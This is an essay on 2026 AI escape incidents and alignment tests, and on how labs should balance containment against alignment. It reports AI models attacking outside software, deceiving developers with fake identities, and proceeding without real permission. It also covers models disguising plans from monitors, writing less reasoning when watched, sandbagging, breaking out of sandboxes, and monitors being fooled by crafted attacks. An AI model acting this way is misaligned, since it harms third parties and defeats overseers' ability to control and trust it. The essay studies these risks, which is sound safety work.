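Astra's record is worse in a test that AISI designed. The test simulated hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses, so Astra could not reach anything real. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for them and created fake identities to deceive their developers, sometimes making honest contributions first to gain trust. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead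 after receiving only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as automated.

Those instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet. When AISI prohibited it more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, a thirtyfold reduction. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it replayed the Claude Opus 4.7 runs with an explicit prohibition. The result also fits AISI's real incident in July. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks the lack of clear instructions about the internet may have contributed to that incident. Developers can easily write better rules, but they can't write one for every situation, and the situations they fail to anticipate may matter most.

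AISI's comparison with the older model is more troubling because the newer model did worse, whereas the newer model did better in every comparison in the table. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests turned off. The 29.2% is well above the 12% in OpenAI's system card, probably because the set-up or the method of counting differed.

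Astra's greater ability may explain part of the difference. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol may have tried and failed more often. Astra's motives would then look better, but it would be no safer, because the harm depends on attacks that succeed. Another possibility is that Astra learned to leave other systems alone in some kinds of task but not in others. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right until someone publishes the rates of attempted and completed attacks side by side.

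In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An improvement in one model evidently doesn't guarantee that its successor will be as good. But OpenAI found the problem before release, so its alignment tests can be useful even when its alignment training falls short.

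### Automating the search for fixes

David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card and has since resigned from OpenAI, doesn't think more money or effort will be enough to solve alignment. In an interview quoted by thezvi, he called it a science problem rather than an engineering problem and said, "we don't know how". Research from Anthropic suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

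In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to fix in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the result with the others. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

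Each failure had three to five tests, which Chen and colleagues scored by how much of the gap to perfection a method closed:

*share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)*

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed three-quarters of its gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

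Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the top score from so many noisy results also exaggerates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved their scores by two points,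 the top one would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

Chen and colleagues also checked their agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor reviewing it. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. However, the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The researchers also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

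A further experiment tested whether a model could align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but it provides little evidence about whether people or much weaker models could align a superintelligence, because Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was aligning (156 versus 158 on an index of general capability).

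The biggest limitation is that nobody tested whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents learned to probe their surroundings. A model might be honest after the automated researchers fix it, then learn to cheat from later training on broken tasks. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. The study was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

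Alignment research is harder to automate when there is no good test for the failure it is meant to fix. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which automated research might fail. The AI doing the research might sabotage it, or might find no solution, which people would at least notice. Or it might produce a convincing safety assessment containing errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then train a more capable model in the false belief that it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider this danger serious even if every AI doing the research is honest, because much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check.

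### When a model can recognise a test

A clean test record is persuasive only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is sound and a 10% chance that it is flawed, where a flawed model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it believes are real but never when it recognises a test. The developer runs 500 tests and sees no misbehaviour.

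| Share of tests a flawed model recognises | Chance that it passes all 500 | Chance that the model is flawed after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 78% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

The clean record is excellent evidence if the model never recognises a test, but if it always does, the developer has learned nothing, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. In the intermediate rows, the model is assumed to recognise tests at random. In practice, it may recognise the most alarming scenarios most easily because real users seldom present them, which would make the most important tests the least informative.

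Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found that 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned that it might be in a test. At a slightly lower setting, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 17 of 10,000 runs compared with 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

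OpenAI's best answer is its simulation of coding work, which used real past tasks. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulations. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulations were also fairly realistic. When a judging model had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

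Leaving out those cases removes only the suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and that it has more control over what it does write. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less, and occasionally evaded the monitor that way. When told to underperform on a test without being detected, it succeeded. OpenAI has found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and most of the evasion occurred when researchers asked for it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the change by directly rewarding or punishing what models write in their reasoning, but it doesn't yet know the cause.

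Test recognition can make bad results harder to interpret too. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes pointed to real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to actual people. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case. It also points out that models in earlier incidents had called real surroundings simulated.

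## How to divide effort between containment and alignment

A laboratory with another million dollars to spend needs to know where the money would prevent more harm, not whether containment or alignment matters more overall. It can use the four factors in a harmful escape (runs, attempts, barrier failures and late responses) to make a simple comparison.

Suppose the laboratory runs its agents 100,000 times. One run in 1,000 includes an attempt to cross the boundary, the barriers fail in one attempt out of 20, and the response comes too late in one breach out of four. That gives 100 attempts, five breaches and 1.25 expected harmful escapes. Halving any one of these three rates would reduce the expected harmful escapes to 0.625. The laboratory should therefore halve whichever rate takes the least effort.

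Suppose halving the share of late responses costs $2 million, halving the barrier failure rate costs $4 million and halving the attempt rate through alignment work costs $10 million, and each further halving of the same rate costs twice as much as the last. A laboratory that spends $10 million on alignment can expect 0.625 harmful escapes. For the same money, it could halve the share of late responses twice and the barrier failure rate once, and expect about 0.16. The next halving of either would then cost $8 million, and after the laboratory had bought both, alignment would be the cheapest option at $10 million. A laboratory with poor monitoring can therefore reasonably spend on monitoring now and alignment later without changing its mind about which matters more.

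Now suppose a more capable model arrives and the barriers fail in half of attempts. The laboratory should expect 50 breaches and 12.5 harmful escapes. Without barriers it would expect 25 harmful escapes, so the barriers only halve the harm, when they used to reduce it by a factor of 20.

Halving any of the rates still halves the total, and each halving now prevents 6.25 harmful escapes instead of 0.625. All three kinds of work have therefore become ten times as valuable, so this change alone doesn't yet justify moving money to alignment. The choice depends on how much the new model has raised the cost of better barriers. Alignment is the better purchase if halving the barriers' failure rate now costs $40 million, but containment is better if the barriers fail because of one shared service that an engineer could remove in a week.

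### What the arithmetic leaves out

Average rates can lead a laboratory to underestimate harmful escapes if the model that tries to escape more often also succeeds more often. Suppose half of the 100,000 runs use an old model that tries to escape in one run out of 5,000 and succeeds in one attempt out of 100. The other half use a new model that tries in nine runs out of 5,000 and succeeds in nine attempts out of 100. The average rates for the two models are still one in 1,000 and one in 20, but the laboratory should expect about 2.05 harmful escapes, nearly all of them by the new model, rather than the 1.25 calculated from the averages.

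Work on one rate can also change another. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Flawed training environments therefore seem able to both raise the attempt rate and undermine monitoring, so repairing them may help with both. But the experiment used only flawed environments, while Anthropic had found problems in just over a tenth of its normal mix, so repairs would probably help less than the result suggests.

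One kind of work can interfere with another. A model that trains under a monitor may learn to avoid triggering its alerts, so Anthropic modified the version of the monitor it uses in training to reduce that incentive. Stronger containment can also delay alignment research. After the July attack, OpenAI paused many research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

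The total also counts every harmful escape equally. Suppose that 1.24 of the 1.25 expected escapes would do $1 million of damage each, and the remaining 0.01 would be a disaster costing $1 billion. A better sandbox that halves the ordinary escapes but can't prevent the disaster reduces the expected loss by about 6%. Alignment work that halves only the chance of the disaster reduces it by about 44%. Containment would have the advantage if alignment training removed careless cheating but missed a model that was hiding its aims, while a strong barrier held that model.

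The real rates are too uncertain for such a calculation to be reliable to the nearest million. In AISI's simulations, a more explicit ban on using the internet cut GPT-6 Astra's attacks thirtyfold. Writing a clear rule costs almost nothing, so a laboratory should write one before it spends anything on containment or alignment.

### Time, people and capability

Containment work can produce results within weeks. A real escape in September is better evidence of this than OpenAI's estimate of how its new monitoring would have handled the July attack. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The barrier failed again, but the response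 was far quicker than in July.

Some alignment work is just as quick. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign of reward hacking. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments where the model had learned the habit. Other alignment work can't be scheduled. The Alignment Research Center, led by Christiano, is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Extra money may not speed up such work much if it arrives only a year before the result is needed, so a laboratory has a reason to fund it early even when monitoring would do more good this month.

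Containment work also tends to become outdated sooner. AISI attacked monitors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found weaknesses in every version it tested, according to the newsletter scenarica. Attacks built by hand scored 14 to 18 out of 100 for suspicion, and an automated search lowered the score to 3 in fewer than 5,000 steps. A developer that discovers such an attack can fix the monitor, but it has to keep searching for new attacks as models improve.

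The alignment of a particular model doesn't reliably carry over to its successor either, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Understanding why training produces misaligned behaviour should stay useful for longer, because researchers can apply it to the next model. The closest equivalent in containment is a test that a laboratory can repeat. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually trying to get out of its training system.

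Security engineers and alignment researchers are only partly interchangeable, so a hire for one field is not always a loss to the other. A network specialist may not know how to investigate a model's motives, but plenty of useful alignment work is ordinary engineering. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. Computing power is easier to move between the two fields. OpenAI's monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, so if the agents need 1,000 processors, the monitors need about 200, which could otherwise run alignment experiments.

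Money usually does the most good in neglected areas, but neither company publishes what it spends on containment or alignment. The neglected area may also be only a small part of either field. Before the July incidents, Anthropic had made a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took precedence over research where necessary. The effort missed test environments, especially those run by outside firms, where Claude got onto the internet. A company that already spends heavily on containment can therefore still benefit greatly from one more cheap check.

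The right balance also depends heavily on which models a laboratory is worried about. Better monitoring and fewer shared services would probably prevent a lot of harm from agents like those of July. A laboratory mainly worried about far more capable systems has more reason to fund alignment, since those systems may defeat every barrier it can afford.

The right balance also changes as a model moves from training to deployment. OpenAI now relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the company relies increasingly on alignment and system-level controls. This seems right, because a sandbox protects only what lies outside it, and an agent with permission to use a customer's files and internet connection can do damage without breaking into anything.

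### Whether containment wins because it can be bought

After the July attack, the newsletter scenarica argued that containment was attracting money for a bad reason: a company can hire people to build a monitor, give it a version number, calculate its running costs and show it to an auditor, but it can't schedule the delivery of a model with the right aims. The newsletter's political example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Shutdown is the remedy for all five of its triggers, although three of them describe misaligned behaviour, such as lying to safety monitors about a model's abilities.

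This is a plausible account of what is easy to require in a contract or law. But scenarica gives no spending figures, so it hasn't shown that containment gets more money, let alone why. Some alignment work is also easy to buy and audit. A laboratory can pay people to repair broken training tasks, and an outsider can count how often a model cheats.

The newsletter also gave a 9% chance that, within a year, a leading laboratory would publicly make a release depend on an alignment result rather than a containment result. OpenAI came close to doing this about two months later, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, wasn't always honest about its actions, and sometimes continued without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described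 the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. That makes the decision less of a sacrifice, but OpenAI still withheld a product because of alignment test results.

Containment can be measured, which is also a good reason to fund it, as scenarica concedes. A laboratory that pays to halve its barrier failures can check whether they fell by half. But a buyer may accept the existence of a monitor as proof that it works. Every customer may also get the same monitor, so an attack that defeats it once could work everywhere it is used.

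### What the companies moved

In its technical report, OpenAI divides its response to the July attack into four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The company promised "significantly more" computing power for monitoring. Three of the four parts belong mainly to containment in the broad sense, but alignment could still cost more than the other three combined.

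Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the initial stage, when a model learns from a huge amount of data) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

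The effort began in April, three months before Anthropic discovered its incidents, and the engineers came from product work. Reliability and privacy are also only partly about containing AI systems. The effort therefore shouldn't be read as a shift from alignment to containment in response to the escapes.

In November Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* gives only the total number of employees, so outsiders can't tell how many went to each area. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy together.

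None of these figures shows a shift between containment and alignment. To show one, a company would have to publish how much staff, money and computing power it gave to each before and after July. The figures do suggest that both companies gave safety work as a whole a larger share of these resources, at least temporarily, and moved much of the increase from work on products and more capable models.

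### Slowing down as a third option

A laboratory can also do fewer runs or delay its next model. Both companies did so in 2026, although most of the pauses were short and covered only part of their work.

| When | Company | What it paused | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Repairing flawed tasks and rebuilding the review process |
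| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Adding a monitor that works in real time |
| Announced in August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardening research systems and expanding monitoring |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Responding to a model that had reached the internet |
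| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Improving security and alignment |

Delay alone only postpones the risk. If the laboratory in the example waits six weeks and then runs the same 100,000 agents with the same safeguards, it should still expect 1.25 harmful escapes. If it uses the time to halve both barrier failures and late responses, it should expect about 0.31. OpenAI removed its models' internet access during its September pause, before training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

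On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They ask the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Christiano wants to go further and slow development now, so that developers have the security and governance they need to slow down more sharply later.

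The signatories turned to the government because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down. OpenAI says its own pause weakened its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were meeting comparable standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September because he thought neither company was acting responsibly.

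Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but he calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he describes a six-week delay as substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between a ninth and a quarter of such a lead. An extra year or two would use up all of it unless Chinese developers slowed down too, so only the longer delay depends on international agreement.

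Even a six-week delay may matter more than it sounds. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. But alignment researchers won't get twice as much done in those six weeks unless AI speeds up their work too.

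In the same essay, Amodei proposes that the law block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Critics of his earlier proposals worried that tighter regulation would restrict competition and let established companies shape the rules.

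Governments have their own reasons to resist a slowdown. OpenAI expects them to take a growing interest in building the most powerful systems, an interest it links to national security and competitiveness. Any rule that slows a country's companies more than its rivals will be hard to sustain.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal disputes the premise that developers need more time to solve misalignment. It calls misalignment an incoherent concept because people apply the term both when a model obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. It points out that every high-profile incident happened in a test designed to probe a model's limits, often with the usual safeguards off. The essay also argues that fear of autonomous AI has distracted people from the more obvious danger of human misuse.

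They are right about the tests, and a developer worried about misuse has good reason to spend more on access controls. Their objection to the concept of alignment is less convincing. If alignment means respecting the limits that developers set, a model is misaligned in both of their examples. They also attribute the July attack to training that rewarded undetected cheating, which is close to OpenAI's explanation. Anyone who accepts that explanation should want developers to change the training, whether or not they call that alignment.

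At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more permanent measure than a delay. They want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and the limits could rise as safety techniques become more trustworthy. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. If they are right, no division of money between containment and alignment would be enough to prevent that.

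The proposal depends on a measure of capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Requiring both

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI models as well as releasing them, so a developer would have to explain why a model was safe enough to train.

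On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. For alignment, a developer would clean up its training tasks, penalise models that exploit them and track whether models recognise tests. For containment, it would have versions of the model being trained attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. Monitoring would include records that nobody can alter and an alert system that automatically pauses a run before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", since it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

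Requiring a laboratory to satisfy all three is different from letting it trade one off against another. Suppose a laboratory will accept 0.1 expected harmful escapes in 100,000 runs, and its response comes too late in one breach out of four. Under a trade-off, it could run a model that attempts to escape in one run out of 1,000 with barriers that fail in one attempt out of 250, or a model that attempts to escape in one run out of ten with barriers that fail in one attempt out of 25,000. Both plans meet the limit, but if the barriers turn out not to hold at all, the laboratory should expect 25 harmful escapes from the first model and 2,500 from the second.

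A joint requirement sets a separate minimum for each safeguard, so the laboratory would have to reject the badly behaved model however good its sandbox seemed. It would also have to spend its next million on whichever minimum it couldn't yet show it had met, even if another safeguard offered a cheaper way to halve the risk. This is less efficient if the estimates are right, but it protects against mistakes in them, which seems worthwhile when the estimates are as poor as they are now.

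OpenAI has begun to put parts of this into practice. It required an alignment evaluation before Astra could be used more widely inside the company, and it promises to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that uses agents has needed an approved safety case since November. A central system called Control Room checks that a job still has permission to run, and can prevent further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request.

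All the parts of a safety case can still be wrong at once. For example, if a model recognises when it is being tested, both the evidence of its alignment and the results of its attacks on the sandbox may be misleading. A company that wants to proceed also has an incentive to find its own argument persuasive. thezvi thought OpenAI's proposal might not be enough, but that fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead of where we are today".

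Outside assessors could help with this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, examining whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

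Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. If it holds all its members to the same minimum standards, a laboratory that stops to repair its sandboxes or retrain a model will have less reason to fear that the other two are moving ahead with weaker safeguards.
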